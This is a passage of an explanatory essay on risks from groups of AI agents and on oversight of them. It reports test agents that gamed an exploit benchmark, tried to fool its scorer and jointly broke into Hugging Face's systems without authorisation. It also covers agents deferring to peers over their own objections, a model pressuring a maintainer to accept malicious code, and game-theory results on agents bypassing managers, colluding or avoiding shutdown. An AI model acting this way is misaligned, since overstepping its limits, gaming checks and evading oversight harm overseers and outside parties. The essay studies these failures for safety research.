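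In the emails, when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped writing to them and carried on, which may be why refusals disappeared. Suppose each of ten agents refuses a certain request 80% of the time, and one willing agent is enough to produce a proposal. If the agents decided independently, all ten would refuse only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Copies of one model don't decide independently, so they would probably all refuse more often than that, but an organisation that can work around a refusal is still less cautious than its members.

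Dividing the work also narrowed what each agent considered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those asked only for a financial forecast or a web search did not. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while the software teams relied on a model's predictions alone in 37 of 50 runs. In one team, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and another agent, which had written a more balanced program, approved it without comment.

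A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap in two of the three settings:

| Setting | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

(These scores run from 0 to 1, and a positive gap means the single agent did better.)

Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation in the news task both alone and in a team, but the team still did worse than the single agent by the same margin. Shen and colleagues found no comparable gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when alone, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so neither is a good test of whether organisations make a well-behaved model worse. The effect is real for some models and tasks, but it does not hold for all of them.

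### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation.

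The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Staff at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to examine about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a message asking for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

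The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended weaknesses. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained a flag, so they began looking for a way to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have useful information about the scorer.

On 11 July, after one agent had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, hundreds of others joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part. They obtained some private data and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. None of this could have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

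OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Anderson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that copies of Mythos 5 coordinated without permission across separate tests, using public code repositories. During that testing, Mythos 5 also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

### How the agents divided the work

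Several agents became coordinators. The most prominent one before the attack sent around 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator.

The agents also developed rules for shared work that let them claim responsibility for a file, veto a plan or ask others to hold off. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't answer. Another agent announced a countdown to give others time to veto its plan, then restored the file from its own copy. The responsible agent later thanked it.

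The rules often failed, though. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and treated silence as consent. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one trusted a signature without checking it.

The board let the agents learn part of the command that started the scorer, which none could have learned from its own attempt. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't see what the scorer does next. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped, and one of them revealed part of the command this way. This required one agent to finish while another was still running, although any copy could have filled either role. A single agent that kept its notes across several attempts could presumably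 have learned the same thing.

METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It also found that by 13 July the agents had not discovered a general way to fool the scorer. It couldn't tell how much of their coordination had helped and how much had distracted them.

### Why they joined the attack

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one reason.

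| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One plan to email a dataset's owner was dropped after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none that did so.

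These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used to analyse records too long for people to read in full. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed that the model's analysis often reflected the point of view of the agent it was examining, so its summaries may make the agents seem better intentioned or better coordinated than they were. The basic facts are more reliable because the investigators could match messages on the board to records of the agents that sent them.

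### Did the group cause the behaviour?

Anderson considers two explanations. The agents may have behaved worse because of what they read on the board, or agents that were already cheating may have gathered there.

There is strong evidence that it gathered them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to find it. Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched took part.

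The tendency to cheat also began before the attack. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of these attempts earned rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat them.

But not all the agents that were already inclined to cheat on a test had a plan to attack another company. The board gave them the means by making one agent's discovery available to hundreds, and it also weakened some agents' objections. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

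OpenAI believes this cooperation came from training in which agents learned to delegate work and communicate. If so, each copy had the tendency to defer to other agents, but only a test with other agents, real or simulated, could have revealed it. OpenAI ran these tests without many of its usual safeguards. In a later evaluation, its standard instructions and scaffold made the model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

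The best way to separate the two explanations would be to give the same model the same tasks without a way to communicate, and count how many agents attacked outside companies. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had withdrawn the research model, even from its own researchers. The available evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. The agents were already willing to cheat before they met, but the group turned many separate attempts into one large attack.

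Shen's experiment supports the idea that working in a group can make agents behave worse, because the researchers chose which agents worked together. We can't use it to estimate how large the effect was at OpenAI, where the agents had different tasks and found one another without permission.

### Did the group have a goal of its own?

Much of the group's behavior is what you would expect from a single agent that wanted to get past the scorer. When one approach stalled, agents tried others, and hundreds switched to Hugging Face when it seemed promising. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score.

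Many of the agents that made these sacrifices thought they had little to lose because seeing a flag they hadn't earned had already ruined their chances. One with a large remaining budget hesitated when others asked it to end its run, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another was reluctant to give up its budget but decided to keep its promise after a second agent pressured it.

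The goal was not new either, since many stuck agents had been trying to fool the scorer before they found the board. The group resembled a collective agent in how it pursued this goal, although its members also blocked one another's work, which a single agent would have had no reason to do. This is a much closer case than any Hammond and colleagues knew of in early 2025, and the risk was obvious. But it is poor evidence that a group can acquire a goal that none of its members had.

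Anderson expects unauthorised groups to become more ambitious than the agents that form them. An agent with a large goal is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help, so groups would tend to form around large goals. Agents at OpenAI did seek help after getting stuck, but the idea that groups form around large goals fits that case less well, because the agents were still trying to pass a test even after they had broken into another company's systems.

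## Could a collection of limited AI services replace a single general agent?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of general models, and each could plan, write code and break into computers. Before such models existed, Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of limited AI systems could eventually do any job, without a general agent that pursues open-ended goals. He called this comprehensive AI services.

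An AI service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation program might draw on more knowledge of history and engineering than any person has, but it takes in one text, returns another and stops. An agent told to make as much money as possible has no such stopping point, so it always has a reason to gain more resources and to keep people from switching it off.

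### Drexler's argument

1. AI systems come from research and development, in which people design, train, test and upgrade them.
2. This work consists of many separate tasks, such as writing training algorithms or building tests, and no single task requires every ability.
3. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these tasks too.
4. One of them is making a new service for a job that no existing service does.
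5. A collection that includes this service can therefore take on any job, so it has general ability.
6. Each service in the collection can still stop once it has delivered its result.
7. General ability therefore doesn't require a single agent with open-ended goals.

Drexler also argues that people pay for results, so if services can deliver all of those results, nobody has a strong practical reason to build a riskier general agent.

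The argument that services could replace a general agent depends on the assumption that AI can automate every human task. If it can, a general agent can't do anything that the services can't, because "comprehensive" services cover every task by definition. Drexler accepts this and says that anyone who disagrees must think the services are infeasible or the idea incoherent. Most critics have instead asked whether a collection of services would be as good, as fast and as cheap as one agent.

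The argument also concerns safety. Drexler wrote that optimised components of AI development systems would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". If developers reward a service for quality and efficiency, any effort it spends on something else counts against it.

### A city's buses as a set of services

Drexler mentions designing and managing space transport as a task that services could do together under human direction. This table uses a simpler case, a city's bus network, with hypothetical details. Its first three services follow Drexler's outline of engineering design.

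| Service | What it delivers | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | The council's wishes in plain words, such as a stop near every home | When the council approves the list |
| Specification | The same wishes as numbers and limits, including a yearly budget | When the list is complete |
| Design | The ten best networks out of thousands it has simulated | After six hours of computing |
| Review | Faults in those ten designs | After checking the tenth |
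| Driving | A bus journey along one route | At the last stop |
| Development | A new service that the city lacks | When the new service passes its tests |

The council picks one of the ten designs. A year later it decides to offer night minibuses that come when a passenger calls, and no existing service can handle the calls. The development service builds and tests one that can.

A single agent that ran the buses would have to do all this work too. Drexler argues that combining the tasks in one system would only hide them. Keeping them separate lets engineers test each part and use one service to criticise another's work. But Drexler acknowledges that connected services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and calls for more research on how to avoid them.

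### Would agents outperform tools?

People had debated a related idea for years. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool works out which action would best achieve a goal and displays the answer, while an agent also takes the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason to expect agents to outcompete tool AIs. A person who has to approve each step becomes a bottleneck. If a road closes, for example, a bus company might need five minutes to compute new routes and five more for a controller to approve them. Instant computing would only halve the delay, while removing the controller as well would eliminate it. The better the AI gets, the more the company gains by leaving the person out.

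The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In computer-assisted chess, people chose most of the moves at first. According to Gwern, human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

Drexler accepts that people are too slow to make some decisions, such as when to launch defensive missiles or trade shares. Strategic decisions leave more time. If a council redesigns its bus network every five years, two weeks of debate does little harm. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from.

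The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, doubts that this division would last. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he points out that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. The company's separate AI systems might then merge into one that runs it, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

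Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to only answer questions. It can also choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

This is a good argument against tools that only give answers, but a weaker one against services, which are allowed to act, as a driverless bus does all day. AlphaGo also fits the definition of a service, since it played against itself during development and the finished program plays a game and stops. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside a program, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to compute. A program can make such choices without a goal that outlasts its task.

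*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan, that plan may be to use the tool as an agent, because the tool is among the most capable resources they have. The owner would still have to accept the plan, but might well do so if they trusted the tool.

Tools can cause harm even if they never become agents. Gwern notes that so many drivers follow Google Maps that its directions change the traffic it predicts. Sending each driver along the road that looks quickest can slow everyone down. This harm comes from the program and its users together, so limiting the program to giving advice doesn't prevent it.

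### Can services share the work?

Ngo thinks that powerful AI services are hard to make safe individually, and that weaker ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Some tasks may be hard to divide among services. While writing about Drexler's ideas, Ngo relied on an overall impression of them that came from many conversations and kept changing. It isn't clear how one service could form such an impression and pass it to a separate writing service. Developers could let services develop their own ways of communicating during training, but then people might not understand what each one did. Ngo writes that if we accepted services like these, we could also call each lobe of the human brain a service.

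Many tasks also require the same abilities. The interview, specification and review services for the buses all need language comprehension and knowledge of how people travel. The city might spend less by buying one system that does all three, and less still if that system could take on new tasks without retraining.

Rohin Shah, who wrote one of the 2019 reviews listed in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, had a similar objection. Shah expected services to come first, but thought a single system trained on a whole task would overtake them once it had enough data and computing power. Image recognition had already developed this way. Shah later added that people would keep using structured collections of services for tasks slightly too hard for a single system, so the boundary between the two would keep moving.

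Drexler replied that skills such as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links, so a system gains little by integrating them closely. This may be true, but language models have made it less important. One model can now do both, along with thousands of other things, because its developers trained it on text about all of them. They didn't need to build a separate system for each.

### Long plans from short services

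The services also need a coordinator. Ngo suspects that combining them for new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world, and that the coordinator would have to keep running for as long as its plans took to carry out. A coordinator with a goal of its own could use the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the coordinator can also consist of bounded services.

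Shah described one way to do this with two services. A planner thinks for an hour, writes a plan and stops. An executor reads the plan, carries out the next step and stops. In the bus company, the planner could write a ten-year expansion plan, and a timer could start the executor every morning. Together the two services would pursue a ten-year goal, even though neither would run for more than an hour at a time.

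At first Shah thought such a pair wouldn't use the dangerous methods of a long-term agent, such as deceiving people who might stop it. Another researcher, Wei Dai, objected that the planner could write those methods into the plan, and Shah agreed.

Limits on how long each component runs therefore don't limit how long the combined system can pursue a goal. The limits still help somewhat, because a person can read the plan before the executor starts, which is harder when the plan exists only inside a neural network. But a company in a hurry could skip that check, and then the limits would offer little protection.

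The exchange also covered timing. Drexler hoped that people would have powerful services before anyone built a dangerous general agent, and could use them to prepare defences. Dai asked why someone wouldn't build an agent out of services as soon as the services existed. Drexler's own report makes this question harder for him to answer, because it says that services would lower the barriers to building general agents and that people will probably build such agents unless someone prevents it.

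Ngo concluded, less confidently than on other points, that technical research should still focus on general agents. If general agents carry a 50% risk of catastrophe and services carry a 5% risk, cutting the risk from agents by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting the risk from services by nine tenths removes only 4.5.

### One general model with many jobs

Drexler's report came out shortly before it became clear from language models how much a single system could learn. Developers now train one large general model at great expense, then adapt it cheaply to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 critique, argues that the report missed the importance of these foundation models. The report's readers could easily have imagined companies training a new model for each task, starting with the cheapest, and automation therefore spreading slowly through the economy.

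In the critique's made-up example, each single-task model costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion once, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

| Tasks automated | Separate models | One adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

If each task needs its own model, automating another task costs as much as automating the first. A general model requires almost all of the spending up front, so automation could spread quickly once somebody has paid for one. Few companies can afford to, which concentrates the industry. Specialised models remain useful because they are cheaper to run. A translation service can probably do without most of a general model's abilities, while an AI chief executive might need them all.

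Foundation models can fit the definition of a service, which limits the result, resources and time but not the ability. However, they weaken some of the safety benefits of using separate services. Drexler wanted engineers to control each component partly by restricting the information and abilities it had. A service that runs on a general model is usually narrow only in the task it is given, so we can infer little from that task about what else it could do. And if the design and review services for the buses both use the same model, the reviewer may overlook the mistakes the designer tends to make.

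Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and thought its general picture was still accurate. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one technology could provide many services. He pointed out that developers still specialise these models through further training and instructions, and that broad ability makes this easier.

He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened the report's argument that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a set of services. General agents seemed easier to build than he had expected, and likely to appear. A language model without goals can also play the part of someone who has them, so a prompt may be enough to turn it into a dangerous agent. But he still knew of no persuasive reason to prefer one powerful agent to a structure of agents with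 limited tasks.

### A patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar idea as a warning. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, suggest that a network of agents may reach this level of ability before any single agent does, and they call such a network a patchwork AGI. Drexler described services that people would build on purpose, but Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a network that becomes generally capable without anyone planning it or immediately noticing.

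In one example, several agents produce a financial report together. One agent takes the request and divides up the work. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into a summary that, in this example, none of the agents could have produced alone.

A group of agents adds more when its members have different abilities. If five agents can each do 60% of all office tasks and their abilities are independent, at least one of them can do about 99% of the tasks (1 − 0.4⁵). If they are copies of one model with the same tools, the group can still do only 60%.

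A coordinator also has to send each task to the right agent. If the five independent agents received tasks at random, the group would complete only 60%. A perfect coordinator would raise that to 99% with the same agents. This is one reason Tomašev and colleagues think the transition could be sudden. Testing each agent separately before and after the coordinator was added would show no difference.

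They expect such networks to grow because the strongest general models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier for agents to use tools and exchange work. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general ability will come later.

Tomašev and colleagues propose detecting a patchwork AGI by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. They would still count a group that included people as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work.

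A current general model with search, documents and a place to run code could produce the whole financial report, so the example is not very convincing. The agents in it are limited mostly by their tools. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that agents may coordinate well because they are copies of one model. That may be true, but copies with the same tools have few complementary skills.

### The predictions in late 2026

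By late 2026, a few companies' general models do a very wide range of specialised jobs. A model usually stops when it finishes the task someone gave it, which fits the idea of AI services well. AI progress has also come mainly through research and development, as Drexler expected, rather than from one model rewriting itself. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research.

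But single models gained broad ability before anyone achieved it by combining many narrower ones. Drexler, Ngo and Shah all expected services to come first, though Ngo and Shah thought a unified system would eventually outperform them.

Gwern was right that people would want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, says that companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. Products such as Claude Code and Codex are evidence of this. Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value was about agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, which these companies don't sell. The claim may still be right about such agents, but it is a poor guide to what customers have chosen.

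The attack on Hugging Face is a more serious problem for the safety argument. Each agent had one bounded task, but hundreds of them still joined the attack. Drexler had expected optimisation to discourage effort outside the task, but OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded such effort.

Drexler could fairly reply that these agents weren't services in his sense, because a service has bounded resources and these agents turned out to have access to the internet. But by that definition, a general model given a limited task is a limited service only if someone enforces the limits from outside.

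Large teams of agents also exist, but the groups at OpenAI and Anthropic are weak evidence about patchwork AGI because they consisted almost entirely of copies of one model. A proper test would compare a group of agents with different abilities to its best member across many kinds of task.

Single models may also improve too quickly for a network of limited services to reach general ability first. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

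Nobody has tried the strictest version of Drexler's proposal, which would reach general ability using only components with narrow abilities, because general models were a quicker route. We therefore don't know how much worse such a system would perform than a general model, or whether its parts would be as easy to control as Drexler hoped.

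## Can a group be hard to stop when each member can be switched off?

Drexler's case for AI services rests partly on people being able to control each service separately. But a group of controllable systems may still be hard to stop. The systems may together get around an off switch that each would obey alone. Or every switch may work, but people may rely on the group so heavily that using one would do too much harm.

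### One machine and its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot designed to do what a person wants, but with incomplete information about what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. Suppose it assigns an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 if the person always judges correctly, because they stop the action whenever it is harmful. If the person is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 0.4. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the person sometimes stops it by mistake.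 For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct or stop it. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes avoids shutdown, because the AI may know that an action is good when the person, who sees less, would stop it.

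### Two agents and one manager

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the game to several agents. In the paper's main example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent, and one manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. The agents choose at the same time and can't communicate.

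Both agents want the firm to profit but disagree about how. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone and the other campaign to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 40% of the first one's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly, especially when little is at stake.

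The first agent expects these profits:

| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

Each agent prefers to ask if the other's campaign is out of the way, so both are corrigible when tested alone. But if the second agent either launches or asks, the first does better by launching. The second agent's best response is then to launch too, since it expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking. Both campaigns go ahead without either agent asking the manager. This is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of definite choices in which neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

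Once the second agent has launched its campaign, the manager can only decide whether to run the first agent's campaign as well. The first agent predicts that a wrong decision would leave the firm running only the bad campaign, so it launches to avoid this risk.

With this manager, an agent asks only if the change it expects its action to make, given what the other agent does, is no bigger than half the variance of its estimate, whether that change is a gain or a loss. Alone, the first agent expects a gain of 0.48, just under the limit of 0.5. If the other campaign is running, the first agent would take 40% of that campaign's budget. Its expected gain is then 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384, but the variance falls to 0.4² × 2 = 0.32, so the limit is only 0.16 and the agent doesn't ask.

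Agrawal and colleagues also proved that any number of corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the values of their actions add together. This might be true of two campaigns in different countries with separate budgets. Whatever the second agent does then adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it can't change which one is best.

They call this guarantee "knife-edge" because slight interactions can break it. If running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects to earn 0.40 alone will expect to add 0.55 when the other launches, which is over the limit. An agent that expects 0.20 alone would expect to add only 0.35, so it would still ask the manager. A small interaction matters only for agents that were already close to bypassing the manager.

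The failure also requires an unreliable manager. In the example, the manager has only a 73% chance of approving a lone campaign worth 1. If the manager never made mistakes, asking would be at least as good as launching or scrapping, whatever the other agent did. The two agents also know they disagree but never revise their estimates, although each has some reason to think the other may be right. And the model lets them bypass the manager, which a well-protected switch might not allow.

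Agrawal and colleagues have proved that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group, but they haven't shown that this is common in practice. They cite experiments in which language models resisted shutdown to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow it. Those experiments tested single agents, so they aren't evidence about groups whose members would each accept shutdown on their own.

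### When both agents ask for help

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), two robots each pick one of two actions or let a person pick for them. The group counts as corrigible only if the game has a single equilibrium and, in that equilibrium, both robots let the person pick.

The simplest case is two factory robots that don't know which of two materials people want them to process. Each robot's best choice doesn't depend on what the other does. If the robots are unsure enough about what people want and confident enough that a person will choose well, both ask that person.

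When the robots don't know whether their interests conflict, both still ask within one range of beliefs. In another range, one robot becomes more willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less reliable, the opposite of what happens in the single-robot game. Dable-Heath and colleagues found this by computing the equilibria and call it counterintuitive.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also considered an AI defending a computer network against an attacker, where only the defender has to be corrigible. They proved that the defender will ask a person who always chooses correctly if it is unsure about the relevant payoffs. It never gains by asking someone who picks at random. Suppose the defender is 70% sure that it should disconnect a server, and both mistakes are equally bad. It should ask only if the person is right more than 70% of the time. The researchers expect defenders to become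 less corrigible as the number of possible actions and attackers grows, because defenders learn less from a fallible person's answer.

In both models, agents generally defer to people when they are unsure and think the people are reliable. This offers little protection if the agents are far more competent than their supervisors, because the agents might correctly conclude that asking would make the outcome worse.

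### Can AI systems keep one another from colluding?

The advertising agents bypassed their manager without cooperating. A group could also work together to avoid control. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which updates an argument from the 2019 report, Drexler says that designers can make such collusion very difficult, even among systems that nobody trusts individually.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
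|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even when some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They have different histories and opposing aims |
| Any two systems can communicate | Each can communicate only through limited channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little |

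Drexler argues that designers have practical reasons to choose the conditions on the right anyway. A city that wants a plan for its power grid, for example, would get better plans by having several different systems compete and others look for faults. If one system hid a weakness in its plan, the weakness would stay hidden only if every critic able to find it kept quiet.

A common objection is that very intelligent systems would find a way to cooperate if all of them could gain from it. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict what the others would probably do. Giving them different aims may not prevent this, since they may still all aim to avoid being shut down. Another worry is that a system trained to catch deception also has to learn a lot about how to deceive.

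Drexler has answered that only something like a theorem could rule out such a promising approach. He also thinks the objection wrongly treats every capable system as an agent with lasting goals, when many could simply answer questions. Neither side has a proof about very intelligent systems.

Drexler's list fits the attack on Hugging Face quite well. Most of the agents were copies of one model, they could communicate freely, and the attack didn't need all of them to take part, so their large number didn't prevent it. This is some evidence that the conditions on the left are dangerous, but it doesn't test a group designed to have the conditions on the right. Designers may also struggle to limit communication, since Anthropic's pricing agents could still match prices through a public board after losing their private channel.

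### When stopping costs too much

A restriction can also stop working even when every agent follows its instructions. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, imagine a delivery system whose supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it. Over time, some agents save approved routes for later use, and others learn to repair broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds routes, vehicles keep entering the region on saved ones. The supervisor can still shut down the whole system, but that stops deliveries everywhere.

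How much harm a shutdown does depends on whether people can manage without the system. Suppose a supermarket chain uses three AI services. The ordering service needs delivery times, the delivery service needs payments for fuel, and the payment service needs order records before it approves a bill. The delivery service then develops a fault that does $50,000 of harm a day, and engineers need to switch it off for three days to repair it. In its first year with these services, the chain still has staff who can plan deliveries by hand, but a few years later it no longer does.

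| | With trained staff | Without trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Services that stop | Delivery | All three |
| Cost of stopping, per day | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Cost of the whole repair | $60,000 | $6 million |
| How long the fault would have to last to justify the repair | 1.2 days | 120 days |

The switch works equally well in both years, and no service resists being switched off. But in the later year, a manager who looks only 90 days ahead would leave the fault alone, because it would do just $4.5 million of harm in that time. If the harm fell on people outside the company, the manager might not count it at all.

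The chain could avoid this by keeping a standby team, but at $5,000 a day, the team would cost about $1.8 million a year. A competitor without a team could spend that money on lower prices.

This example is hypothetical, and people have stopped several real systems with acceptable disruption. Waymo suspended its taxi service during the San Francisco blackout, and the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds during the flash crash. However, neither system provided most of a city's food or electricity.

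### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, extends this kind of dependence to a whole economy. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells several versions of one story, which goes roughly like this:

1. Companies buy AI assistants that help managers make decisions, and managers soon let the software do most of their work.
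2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the rest follow.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with one another. Together they form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside.
4. Software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. Deals happen too fast for regulators to follow. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones.
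6. Some people ask governments to shut the web down, but governments can't do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

The sixth step is the supermarket's problem on a much larger scale. By then, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are well defended.

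Critch thinks the order of events matters little because competition leads to the same outcome in each version of the scenario. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, in another the banks automate themselves instead of being replaced, and a fast version takes little more than a year. Similarly, a group walking to a restaurant will probably get there even if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. If a government shut down one company in the web, another could take over its customers. Critch therefore proposes reducing competitive pressure as well as improving each AI system.

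Critch avoids calling the web an agent because doing so would confuse more than it helped. The story doesn't require the group to have a goal, but it does require the companies' aims to have drifted away from human interests. One objection is that a company whose AI served its owners could automate just as fully and compete just as well without destroying the water they drink. But a company can serve its owners while harming everyone else, so the objection is stronger if the owners suffer the damage too or a government makes them pay for it.

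### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without any sudden jump in AI ability or any plan by AI systems to seize power. They expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Institutions that no longer need people would then have less reason to serve them.

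The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* examines this argument for the economy, culture and the state, and disagrees with much of it.

| | Why it has depended on people | What AI could change | The essay's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers | People stop earning wages | People still own the companies and can tax income earned by AI |
| Culture | A culture dies out if it stops people from supporting themselves | Harmful ideas can spread without that limit | People still decide what to spend their money on |
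| State | Governments benefit from productive citizens | Governments have less reason to look after citizens | The people in charge still want to keep their own power |

The replies in the table mostly protect people who own a lot or hold high office. The essay accepts this and considers an extreme concentration of power among a few people much more likely than everyone losing power. Its guess is that if researchers had solved the problem of making AI do what people want, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

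The difference between these outcomes may be small for most people, but it affects whether anyone could still stop the system. A small group that kept control could change course even if nobody else could.

### Would people step in?

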